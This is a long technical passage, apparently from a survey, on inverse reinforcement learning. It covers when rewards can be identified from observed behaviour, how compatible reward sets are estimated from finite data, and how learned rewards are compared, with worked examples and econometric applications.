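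α [log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)] = γ Σ [τ(s′ | s, a) − τ(s′ | s, b)] v(s′), with the sum over s′

for every state s and all actions a and b. The function v is the soft value.

Many policies fail this condition, so behaviour can refute the assumption, whereas it cannot refute an anchor. In the original two-state environment, the condition requires the log-odds of gambling to be −D/4 in state 1 and D/4 in state 2, where D is the value of state 1 minus the value of state 2. An agent that wants to leave state 1 should want to stay in state 2. The agent in the example has log-odds of 0.5 in both states, so no state-only reward explains its behaviour.

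An agent that gambles 73% of the time in state 1 and 27% in state 2 passes the test. Its log-odds are 1 and −1, so state 2 is worth 4 more than state 1. The reward per step is then 3 higher in state 2, and only a constant remains unknown. Passing does not prove that the reward depends only on the state, because rewards that depend on the action can produce the same policy.

The reward is unique up to a constant if no function of the next state, other than a constant, has the same average under every action. Informally, this means the agent can influence everything it might care about. Suppose day and night alternate whatever the agent does, and the discount is 0.5. Adding 1 to the reward in every daytime state and subtracting 2 in every night-time state doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because each day's bonus cancels against the following night's penalty after discounting. Observing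 the agent therefore can't reveal whether it likes the night. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme case, in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. Even if the reward in one state is 10 higher than in the rest, a soft-optimal agent still chooses its actions uniformly at random.

For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues restate the condition in terms of links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all states. The same rule holds for random transitions if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. Links alone are not enough in this case, because an environment with a single action that can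 lead anywhere links all its states but gives the agent no choices. An earlier version of the rule, by Fu, Luo and Levine, did not state the requirement on actions precisely.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine built the state-only assumption into a learning algorithm in 2018. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains two models against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learning policy, and the policy learns to make its transitions look like the demonstrator's. The discriminator gives each transition the score

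f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

and puts the probability that it came from the demonstrator at exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)). The function g should become the reward, while h should absorb any potential shaping.

Kang derives what the two models learn if training reaches its exact equilibrium. The policy then matches the demonstrator's, so the best discriminator always outputs 1/2. This requires exp(f) = π(a | s), so the score f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability. Adversarial training therefore gives no more information than counting the demonstrator's actions. Any further information has to come from how the score splits into g and h.

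Suppose the transitions are deterministic and the true reward is r(s). The logarithm of the policy is then r(s) + γ W(s′) − W(s). Setting this equal to the score and rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = [h(s) − W(s)] − γ [h(s′) − W(s′)]

Only the last bracket depends on the next state, so h − W must have the same value at every state that can follow s. If links connect all the states, h − W is the same constant c everywhere. Then g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c, so the algorithm has recovered the reward up to a constant.

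Kang shows that each condition is necessary. If g may depend on the action, it can offset any choice of h, and the reward is again determined only up to shaping. Random transitions cause a different problem, because the score depends on where the agent lands but the logarithm of the policy does not. In the two-state example, a gamble from state 1 must get the same score wherever it ends, which forces h(1) = h(2). Staying then gets the same score as gambling, so the discriminator cannot match any agent that prefers one to the other, including the agent with the state-only reward. Zhan and colleagues later replace h(s′) with its expected value. This fixes the problem with the score, but the reward is still unique only if the agent's actions influence the next state as Cao and colleagues require.

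Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can work in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine in which a simulated four-legged ant lost the use of two legs at test time. The ant learned to crawl using the reward from this method. An ant trained with an older adversarial method failed completely, because that method rewards behaviour for resembling the expert's in the training environment. But Rawat and Rust doubt that the theorem covers many economic problems, where rewards usually depend on the action.

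### Anchors for rewards over text

One response is to combine the adversarial method with an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and others (not the Lee of *Pointwise or Pairwise*) applied this to serialised fiction in 2026. After each chapter, a reader either continues or quits. Quitting is the anchor. It has a reward of 0 and leads to a final state with a value of 0, so the value of a chapter's state is the negative log of the probability of quitting there.

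Suppose 5% of readers quit after one chapter and 20% after the next, so that the states at those two points have values of 3.0 and 1.6. With a discount of 0.9, the reward for reading on from the first is log 0.95 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 1.6, or about 1.5. Lee and others fitted a neural network that calculates such rewards from a chapter's text, and used it to predict the effect of new pricing. The predictions favoured making weak chapters free and putting paywalls at engaging ones.

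The calculation assumes that quitting is worth the same after every chapter. If quitting at a cliffhanger is unpleasant, fewer readers quit there, and the method overstates how much they enjoy reading on.

For reward models that score a language model's answers, the two quality thresholds of Fang and colleagues serve as an anchor if errors are normally distributed and each threshold marks the same level of quality for every answer.

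*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the reward may depend on. The method splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. The other part is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length and flattery, and an adversarial objective removes from it anything that predicts people's preferences. On mathematical and dialogue tasks, the method produced better language models than existing reward models did, and its scores depended less on length and flattery.

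This is useful, but it does not make the reward identifiable. The objective separates features by whether they predict the labels. If people in the training data usually prefer the longer answer, length predicts the labels too, and the comparisons don't show that it is irrelevant. To separate length from quality, a developer would need pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

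Data from different conditions can narrow the set of rewards, though more data of the same kind does not. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward but their discounts or transition probabilities differ enough, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. This is because changing an action's future consequences shows how much of its appeal came from them.

The next table gives the probability of gambling in the two-state example under three sets of conditions. The anchored reward is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5).

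| Conditions | True reward, state 1 | True reward, state 2 | Anchored reward, both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, discount 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Staying in state 2 leads to state 1 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Original transitions, discount 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The first row cannot distinguish the two rewards, but either of the others can. A patient agent cares more about being in state 1, so it gambles less there and more elsewhere.

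The first two rows are enough to recover the true reward by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ be the immediate reward of gambling minus that of staying, in states 1 and 2. Let D be how much more state 1 is worth than state 2 in the original environment, and D′ the same difference in the new one. The log-odds of gambling are

| State | Original environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 = x₁ − D/4 | 0.62 = x₁ − D′/4 |
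| 2 | 0.50 = x₂ + D/4 | −0.38 = x₂ − D′/4 |

Subtracting within each row removes the immediate rewards and leaves D − D′ = 0.48 and D + D′ = 3.52, so D = 2, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The agent stays equally often in both states of the original environment, so staying must give D/2 = 1 more reward in state 1. The reward is (1, 2, 0, 0) plus an unknown constant.

Cao and colleagues write down the linear equations that a change to the reward must satisfy to be undetectable in both environments. The environments differ enough if only constant changes satisfy these equations. Nearly identical environments may still meet this condition, but small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the estimated reward. In the example, estimating D from two discounts involves dividing by the difference between them, so a second discount of 0.51 would be far less useful than one of 0.9.

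Rawat and Rust point out that experiments of this kind are a luxury. An observer who uses two people instead of one must also assume that both have the same reward. Rawat and Rust cite a result by Yao and others that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal the discount factors as well as the rewards.

Transfer to new environments does not always require identifying a unique reward. According to Rawat and Rust, Rolland and others proved in 2022 that linearly independent transition matrices across the observed environments guarantee transfer without full identification. For example, an observer could watch an agent in many environments where night follows day regardless of the agent's actions, and never learn whether it likes the night. That preference does not matter in any new environment where night still follows day in this way, though it would if the agent could sleep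 through the night.

### Deadlines and tests for identifiability

A deadline can replace the second environment. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, the potential that shaping adds at the last step is never subtracted, so shaping can change what the agent does.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example makes only two decisions, and nothing after them has any value. At the last decision, only immediate rewards matter. The agent then gambles 73% of the time in state 1 and 50% of the time in state 2, so in state 1 the reward for gambling is 1 higher than the reward for staying, and in state 2 the two rewards are equal. At the first decision, the log-odds of gambling in state 1 are 0.595 instead of 1. The difference of 0.405 is D/4, so state 1 is worth 1.62 more than state 2 at the last decision. The better choice of actions in state 1 accounts for 0.62 of this, and the remaining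 1 is how much higher the reward for staying is in state 1 than in state 2. The observer again knows all the rewards except for a constant.

Kim and colleagues study which environments allow this. They call a reward weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the return of every trajectory up to a constant for each start state, and strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair up to one constant. They prove that the reward is always weakly identifiable when the agent is soft-optimal, transitions are deterministic and there is a single start state.

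To test for strong identifiability, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow to every pair that can follow it. If every point can be reached from every other and the deadline is long enough, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the lengths of the graph's cycles have no common factor greater than 1. One action that leaves the state unchanged is enough, because it creates a cycle of length 1. They give an algorithm that checks the cycles in time proportional to the number of arrows. A second algorithm handles graphs that are less well connected, but it can only confirm that a reward is identifiable, not rule it out.

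Their practical advice to a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze is to let the mouse stand still. This advice depends on the trial having a deadline, because a mouse that knows when the trial will end behaves differently as the end approaches. If the trial had the same probability of ending at every moment, the mouse would have no deadline to react to. The constant risk would act as a discount, and the ambiguity would return.

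Cao and colleagues extend the theory to random transitions and to tasks with a known final reward. Checking their condition directly means going through sequences of actions, whose number grows exponentially with the deadline. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found a faster test. They write one linear equation for each step, state and action:

α log π(a | s, t) = R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) W(s′, t + 1) − W(s, t), with the sum over s′

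The unknowns are the rewards and the soft values at every step. Standard linear algebra finds all changes to the unknowns that leave the left-hand side the same. If the only such change to the rewards is adding a constant, the rewards are strongly identifiable. The test takes polynomial time and describes the remaining ambiguity when the rewards are not strongly identifiable.

One experiment used a five-by-five grid with a deadline of 15 steps. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved at random or stayed where it was. The reward was strongly identifiable in this setting, but not when the agent was unable to stay in the same cell, because each step then took it from a black square to a white one or back, as on a chessboard.

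Shehab and colleagues also allow for prior knowledge that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the two-state example without a deadline, suppose the user knows the reward is one amount for being in state 1 plus another for gambling there. Behaviour then determines that both amounts are 1, with no constant left free. But a policy in this environment has two independent numbers and the reward has two weights, so some choice of weights fits any policy. The user therefore could not tell from the policy if the features were wrong. The assumption would be testable if there were fewer features than independent numbers in the policy.

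### Wrong discounts and wrong transition probabilities

All these methods take the discount and the transition probabilities as given. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to errors in either. If a model's predictions do not change under potential shaping, a learner that assumes the wrong discount can infer a reward whose optimal policies differ from those of the true reward, except in environments where actions do not affect the next state. A learner that assumes the wrong transition probabilities can make the same error under any model whose predictions do not change under next-state redistribution. Both results cover optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents.

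The example shows how assuming the wrong discount distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an observer knows the correct rewards for staying, 1 and 0, but assumes a discount of 0.9 instead of 0.5. State 1 then seems to be worth 10 more than state 2, instead of 2 more. An agent that valued state 1 so highly would be reluctant to gamble there and eager to gamble in state 2. The real agent gambles equally often in both, so the observer infers a large reward for gambling in state 1 and a penalty for gambling in state 2. The inferred reward is (1, 6, 0, −4). At the true discount, the optimal policy for this reward stays in state 2, and its true return is 2.67 instead of 3.

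An observer who also makes predictions with a discount of 0.9 will not notice the error in the original environment, because the wrong reward and the wrong discount together reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly. Skalse and Abate call their result on the discount surprising. They note that researchers usually choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used.

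Their theorem, however, requires exactly the same optimal policies whatever the true reward is. They expect small errors in the discount or the probabilities to lead to similar policies, but leave the analysis to later work. In the example, the learned reward has the correct optimal policy as long as the assumed discount is below 0.75.

An observer can estimate transition probabilities by counting transitions, but an agent acts on the probabilities it believes in. Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that these beliefs match the real frequencies. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If someone gambles more often because they overestimate their chance of winning, an observer who assumes rational expectations mistakes the optimism for a higher reward. In some settings, researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study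 of professional tennis players by Anderson and others, which assumes that the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and uses the choice of serve to infer what the player believes about the odds.

### One reward or the whole set

Researchers disagree about what to do when the data leave many rewards possible. Many econometricians add assumptions until one reward remains. A single reward gives a single forecast, and readers can see and dispute the assumption behind it. Kang prefers to use anchors to single out a reward because they work with random transitions and with rewards that depend on the action. Kim and colleagues add that scientists can learn little about what drives an animal or an investor from a large set of very different rewards.

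Any reward that explains the behaviour is enough for imitation, but Shehab and colleagues consider it necessary to find all such rewards to understand an agent or predict its behaviour elsewhere. The feasible set contains every reward compatible with the data and the assumed model of behaviour. Rawat and Rust quote economists who combine "caution" with "room for optimism". The optimism comes from the fact that some predictions are the same for every reward in the set.

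The two-state example has a feasible set that is small enough to write down. With the reward for staying in state 2 fixed at 0, the rewards compatible with the original policy are

(D/2, 0.5 + 3D/4, 0, 0.5 − D/4)

where D can be any number. The true reward has D = 2 and the anchored one has D = 0. In the environment where staying in state 2 leads to state 1, gambling is optimal in state 1 for every D, so that prediction needs no further assumption. In state 2, staying is optimal if D is above 1 and gambling is optimal if it is below. The user therefore does not need the exact reward. It is enough to know whether staying pays at least 0.5 more in state 1 than in state 2, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it pays exactly the same.

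I think the set is the better starting point for predictions about a new environment, because it shows which assumption the answer depends on.

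## Estimating compatible rewards from finite data

Even unlimited demonstrations are usually compatible with many rewards. Real data is also finite, so the observer can only estimate the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities, and errors in these estimates carry over to the rewards. Some researchers estimate the whole set of compatible rewards, while others use a rule to choose one reward from the set and estimate only that one.

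### The feasible set as a list of inequalities

If a demonstrator with policy π visits every state, its policy is optimal for a reward exactly when no action improves on it:

R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′) ≤ Vπ(s), with the sum over s′

for every state and action. Vπ is a weighted sum of rewards, so these inequalities are linear in the reward. For the agent that always gambles in the two-state example, they become

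R(1, stay) ≤ ¾ R(1, gamble) + ¼ R(2, gamble)

R(2, stay) ≤ ¼ R(1, gamble) + ¾ R(2, gamble)

The weights on the right come from the transition probabilities, which the observer has to estimate by counting. If 45 of 100 gambles land in state 2, the estimated weights in the first inequality are 0.775 and 0.225. The reward (1.52, 2, 0, 0) satisfies the estimated inequality, where the limit for staying in state 1 is 1.55, but violates the true one, where the limit is 1.5.

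The sample complexity of this problem is the number of observations needed to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the estimated set is within a distance ε of the true one. Researchers count observations of the demonstrator's actions separately from observations of the environment's transitions. In the easiest setting, the learner can request either kind of observation in any state. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) reports that the best-known algorithms for this setting need a number of requests that grows at most quadratically with the number of states, and that every algorithm needs more requests as the number of states grows.

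Knowing more about the form of the reward does not remove the dependence on the number of states. Lazzati and colleagues prove this using a task with two actions. In every state, the first action gives a reward of θ and the second gives 0, where θ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state, θ must be 0. A learner that has seen the first action in all but one of a million states therefore cannot tell whether the feasible set is an interval or a point. It needs to observe the demonstrator at least once in every state, which is impossible when states are images or positions on a road.

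### Scoring rewards by how well they fit

The difficulty arises because a reward either belongs to the feasible set or does not. Lazzati and colleagues replace this test with a score, the return that the demonstrator gives up under the reward R:

score(R) = J⋆(R) − Jπ(R)

where J⋆(R) is the highest return that any policy can achieve. The feasible set contains the rewards with a score of zero.

In their example, a person eats a muffin when they could have had cake or soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the muffin and soup. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so the feasible set excludes both. The first scores 0.01 and the second scores 1, because the first comes much closer to making the muffin optimal.

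The score also changes little when the learner misses a state. In the task with a million equally likely states, suppose the demonstrator takes the second action in one of them. The score of θ = 1 rises from zero to one millionth, although the feasible set shrinks from an interval to a point.

A feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, instead checks one reward at a time and accepts it if its estimated score is below a threshold. It first explores the environment without a reward, so it can later estimate J⋆ for any reward. For each candidate, it estimates the demonstrator's return by averaging the candidate reward's total over the demonstrations. If the estimated scores are accurate to within ε, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true score is within ε of the threshold.

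The next table shows how the sufficient number of trajectories grows for tasks with H steps, S states and A actions. It leaves out constants, most logarithms and the dependence on δ.

| Rewards to score | Demonstrations | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards | H³SA/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| A short list of k rewards | H² log k/ε² | H³SA k log k/ε² |
| Linear in d features, as are the transitions | H³d/ε² | H⁵d²/ε² |

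In the first row, doubling the number of steps multiplies both numbers by eight. The second row needs far fewer demonstrations because the learner only has to estimate k averages. The numbers in the last row don't depend on the number of states, a dependence that estimating the feasible set could not avoid. When the demonstrator is optimal, a lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better than the exploration number in the first row.

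A low score is weak evidence for a reward. Dividing any reward by 100 also divides its score by 100, and the zero reward always scores zero. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the soup and 0 for the cake has the same score as the first candidate, but an agent that maximises it eats soup. Lazzati and colleagues regard this as correct, because the demonstration doesn't show how soup compares with cake.

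### Why a fixed log gives two sets

CATY-IRL can explore, but researchers who study drivers or patients often have only a log of past behavior. If an action never appears in the log, the observer does not know where it leads. J⋆ depends on where that action leads, so even an unlimited log does not determine the reward's score. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with two environments that differ only in the effect of an action the demonstrator never takes. The same reward scores 0 in one environment and 1 in the other.

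The observer can at best compute the lowest and highest score over all environments consistent with the log. This gives an inner set of rewards that are feasible in every such environment and an outer set of rewards that are feasible in at least one. The true feasible set contains the inner set and lies within the outer set.

In the two-state example, an agent that always gambles leaves no record of what staying does, so the next table gives the range of scores when staying could lead to either state with any probability.

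| Reward vector | Lowest score | Highest score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | inner set |
| (1, 2, 0, 0), true | 0 | 0.2 | outer set only |
| (3, 2, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | outside both |

The true reward is not in the inner set because staying in state 2 might lead to state 1, and the agent should then stay there. An observer who keeps only the inner set to be safe would therefore discard the true reward, while keeping the outer set would retain it along with rewards the observer could rule out if they knew the environment.

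Rare actions cause a milder form of the same problem. The offline version of the algorithm needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/p, where p is the smallest nonzero probability that the log's policy reaches a particular state-action pair at a particular step. If the rarest pair appears in one trajectory out of a thousand, this factor is 1,000.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer may have no optimal demonstrator at all. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied deadlines), assume instead that each demonstrator k comes with a number εₖ, an upper limit on how far its return falls short of the optimum. A reward is compatible with all of them if some function v of states satisfies

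v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) v(s′), with the sum over s′, for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ dₖ(s, a) R(s, a) ≤ εₖ, for every demonstrator k

Here μ is the start distribution and dₖ is demonstrator k's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1. The first condition makes v at least as large as the optimal value function. The first sum in the second condition is then at least the best possible return, so the second condition keeps each demonstrator within its limit. Both conditions are linear in R and v, so standard linear programming can search the set. Rewards must be nonnegative and sum to 1, because otherwise shrinking a reward would satisfy any limit.

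A second poor demonstrator can rule out rewards that the first one allows. In the two-state example, suppose one demonstrator always stays in state 1, and the observer knows that its return is at most 1 below the optimum. The reward (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), which has the same total as the true reward, passes this test because staying in state 1 is optimal under it. A second demonstrator gambles in state 1 and stays in state 2, and its return is known to be at most 1/3 below the optimum. Under the same reward, it would earn 2, which is 1 below the best return of 3, so this reward fails the second test. The true reward passes both tests.

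Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks the set if

ε′ < α / m

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's limit, α is the share of its occupancy on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and m is the number of pairs they did visit. To see why, consider a reward that pays 1/m on each of the m pairs and nothing elsewhere. Earlier demonstrators always collect the maximum, so they cannot rule it out. The new demonstrator misses a share α of it and falls short by α/m. If that exceeds its limit, the reward leaves the set. With 20 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends a tenth of its time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.005. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

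Kim and colleagues also give two upper bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward that remains in the set. Both assume that the stated limits do not exclude the rewards the observer is looking for. In the first, the shortfall is at most the distance between any weighted mixture of the demonstrators and the optimal occupancy measure, plus the mixture's average limit. The shortfall is therefore small if some mixture is nearly optimal.

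The other guarantee does not need good demonstrators. Let R̃ be a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose that for some correct reward R′, a demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its limit εₖ, and that changing R′ to R̃ increases the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator. Under R̃, the demonstrator then trails the optimal policy by more than εₖ − δ, and the optimal policy trails the best policy for R̃ by more than δ. The demonstrator's total shortfall therefore exceeds εₖ, so R̃ is not in the set. If such a demonstrator exists for every wrong reward, no reward left in the set makes the optimal policy fall short by more than δ. The limits must be nearly exact, which is hard to ensure when they are guesses.

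In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. When each demonstrator knew only one portal, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a standard maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their mistakes. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall fell to 0.002 with the first method and 0.330 with the maximum-entropy method.

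This measure doesn't rule out a constant reward, which has a shortfall of zero and satisfies every demonstrator's limit. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. This rules out the constant reward if any other reward in the set favours the demonstrators over the baseline.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. When trained on demonstrations from all five, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than chance. Because the demonstrators' limits may be unknown in practice, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance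 on held-out data.

### Estimating one representative

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping, so a rule can select one of them. The simplest is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) calls this a pseudo-reward and proves that it gives the correct difference in return between any two policies, because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

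*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) chooses the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits each state-action pair in the long run. The next table shows both choices, along with the reward that has staying as the anchor action, for an agent that gambles with probability 0.62 in both states, with α = 1.

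| Rule | Reward vector | Return from always gambling | Return from staying in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the policy | (−0.97, −0.47, −0.97, −0.47) | −0.95 | −1.95 |
| Staying pays 0 | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Smallest average square | (−0.31, 0.19, −0.31, 0.19) | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| True reward | (1, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |

The difference between the last two columns is 1 in every row, so an observer can estimate this difference from the log without knowing which reward is true. With 1,000 observed choices in each state and known transition probabilities, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.23. Quadrupling the number of choices halves the interval's width.

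Such intervals are harder to obtain when the observer estimates the policy with a flexible method, such as a neural network. These methods smooth the data, which biases the estimated returns. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction based on the gap between the actions the agent took and the probabilities the fitted policy gave them, with a similar term for transitions. This removes the bias to first order. The remaining error shrinks like 1/√n with n trajectories, and ordinary normal confidence intervals become valid as n grows. The result requires every action to keep some minimum probability and the first estimates to improve fast enough.

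The method also covers some changes to the task, such as a platform removing an option. In that case, it gives an interval for how much the agent's return would change after the agent adapts. Predictions for new transition probabilities or a new discount generally require a further assumption about the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues allow any assumption that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state, and an anchor action is a special case.

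A confidence interval does not account for doubt about that assumption. More data make the observer more certain of the representative but do not bring it closer to the true reward. If staying is the anchor in the two-state example, the interval for the reward of gambling in state 2 narrows around 0.5 as the log grows, although the true value is 0.

Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in estimating their representative reward from a finite log. They fit the policy by maximum likelihood, take its logarithm and project the result to obtain the representative. The projection does not increase errors, so the reward is about as hard to estimate as the policy. Successive steps in a log are correlated, so the bound depends on the number of steps divided by the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state.

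When states are continuous, the rate at which the error shrinks depends on how smooth the soft Q-function is. If it has smoothness b (roughly, the number of derivatives) and the state has d dimensions, the squared error after N steps shrinks like N to the power −2b/(2b + d), ignoring logarithmic factors. With b = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 11 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same power of N, so no algorithm can improve on that power without stronger assumptions. If the transition probabilities are unknown, approximating them adds error, which is larger for discounts close to 1.

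A reward with few unknown parameters is much easier to learn. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, provided that different weights lead to different behaviour. If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. The demonstrator does not need to visit every state for their result to hold.

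The error measure gives more importance to weights that strongly affect the demonstrator's behaviour. The estimate of a weight that hardly affects this behaviour can be far off without raising the measured error much, although that weight may matter in another environment. Errors in combinations of weights that never affect the policy do not add to the measured error. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the estimate converges to the weights whose policy comes closest to it, and these weights need not describe what anyone wants.

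### What records of real decisions add

Economists have estimated rewards from records of real decisions since the 1980s. In Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, a maintenance manager repeatedly chose between replacing an engine and keeping it in service. Replacing early costs money and waiting risks a breakdown, so the timing of the replacements is evidence of how the manager weighed the two.

Rawat and Rust describe how economists extract that information. The nested fixed-point method starts with a set of reward parameters, solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the likelihood of the recorded choices. It then adjusts the parameters and repeats until the likelihood stops rising. Solving the equation repeatedly is slow when there are many states. Hotz and Miller's method avoids this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the record. It is faster but less precise, because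 the estimated probabilities are noisy.

Both methods usually assume a reward with a few parameters, such as the cost of a new engine. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to define such a parameter as part of the best linear approximation to a normalised reward, so it has a clear meaning even if the true reward is not linear. Its unit is still arbitrary, so an economist who wants the cost in dollars needs a price from another source.

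A simulated demonstrator usually follows the assumed model exactly, but a real manager may not, and a model with few parameters can fail to predict what he does next. Real decisions therefore test the model in a way that simulations cannot. Rawat and Rust mention a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in which a maximum-entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in held-out data. This is good evidence that the model captured how drivers choose routes there.

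Accurately predicting held-back routes from the same city is weak evidence about the drivers' reward, because all rewards that differ only by potential shaping predict the same routes. The bus manager's record has the same limit. It also cannot show whether he made an early replacement because breakdowns are costly or because he overestimates how often they happen. His true rewards are unknown, so we cannot check the estimates against them.

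A change in the environment allows a stronger test, because rewards that predicted the same behaviour before the change can predict different behaviour after it. The study of Danish car taxes, for example, predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the petrol tax would make most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If Denmark adopted the reform, economists could check the predictions about revenue and emissions against official figures. They could not check the prediction about welfare this way, because the study measures welfare with the preferences it inferred.

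## Measuring the distance between a learned and a true reward

In a simulated task, the experimenter writes the true reward and can check a learned reward against it. The usual check is to train an agent on the learned reward and measure its return under the true one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, object that this takes a lot of computation and that a low return can come from either a bad reward or failed training. A high return can also mislead, because a reward that leads to the right behaviour in one environment may fail in another.

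Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the two reward functions directly, without training an agent. The plain distance between two reward functions is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues explain why this distance doesn't reliably show whether two rewards rank policies alike. In the two-state example, the reward vector (1, 2, 0, 0) and 100 times that vector are 221 apart, although they rank all policies the same way. Multiplying the vector by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards that are only 0.04 apart but rank policies in opposite orders. Potential shaping and next-state redistribution can also move a reward arbitrarily far without changing the ranking.

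Three measures deal with this by putting each reward in a standard form, removing its scale and then measuring a distance. They differ mainly in the standard form they use.

### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Gleave and colleagues published the first of them, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), in June 2020. Its standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′)]

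A is a random action, and S and S′ are independent random states. The user chooses their distributions, so the formula needs no transition probabilities. Shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by Φ(s). This lowers the first term and the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so Φ(s) cancels when the formula subtracts one from the other. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant.

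The second and third steps use the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, and it reaches 1 for a reward and its negative.

In the two-state example, let all states and actions have equal weight, and let impossible transitions have a true reward of 0. The average reward is then 1.25 for leaving state 1 and 0 for leaving state 2, or 0.625 overall. The standard form of the reward for winning the gamble from state 1 is 4 + 0 − 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.625 = 2.44. Shaping with Φ(1) = 2 lowers the raw reward for the win from 4 to 2, but its standard form is still 2.44.

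Because S′ is independent of the state and action, EPIC also uses the rewards of impossible transitions, such as choosing to stay in state 1 but ending up in state 2. If the shaped reward is 0 on those transitions instead of following the shaping formula, the EPIC distance rises from 0 to 0.28, although no agent could notice the difference. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is a serious problem for learned rewards, because a model may give any value to a transition that is absent from its training data, such as a robot teleporting across a room.

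Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″)]

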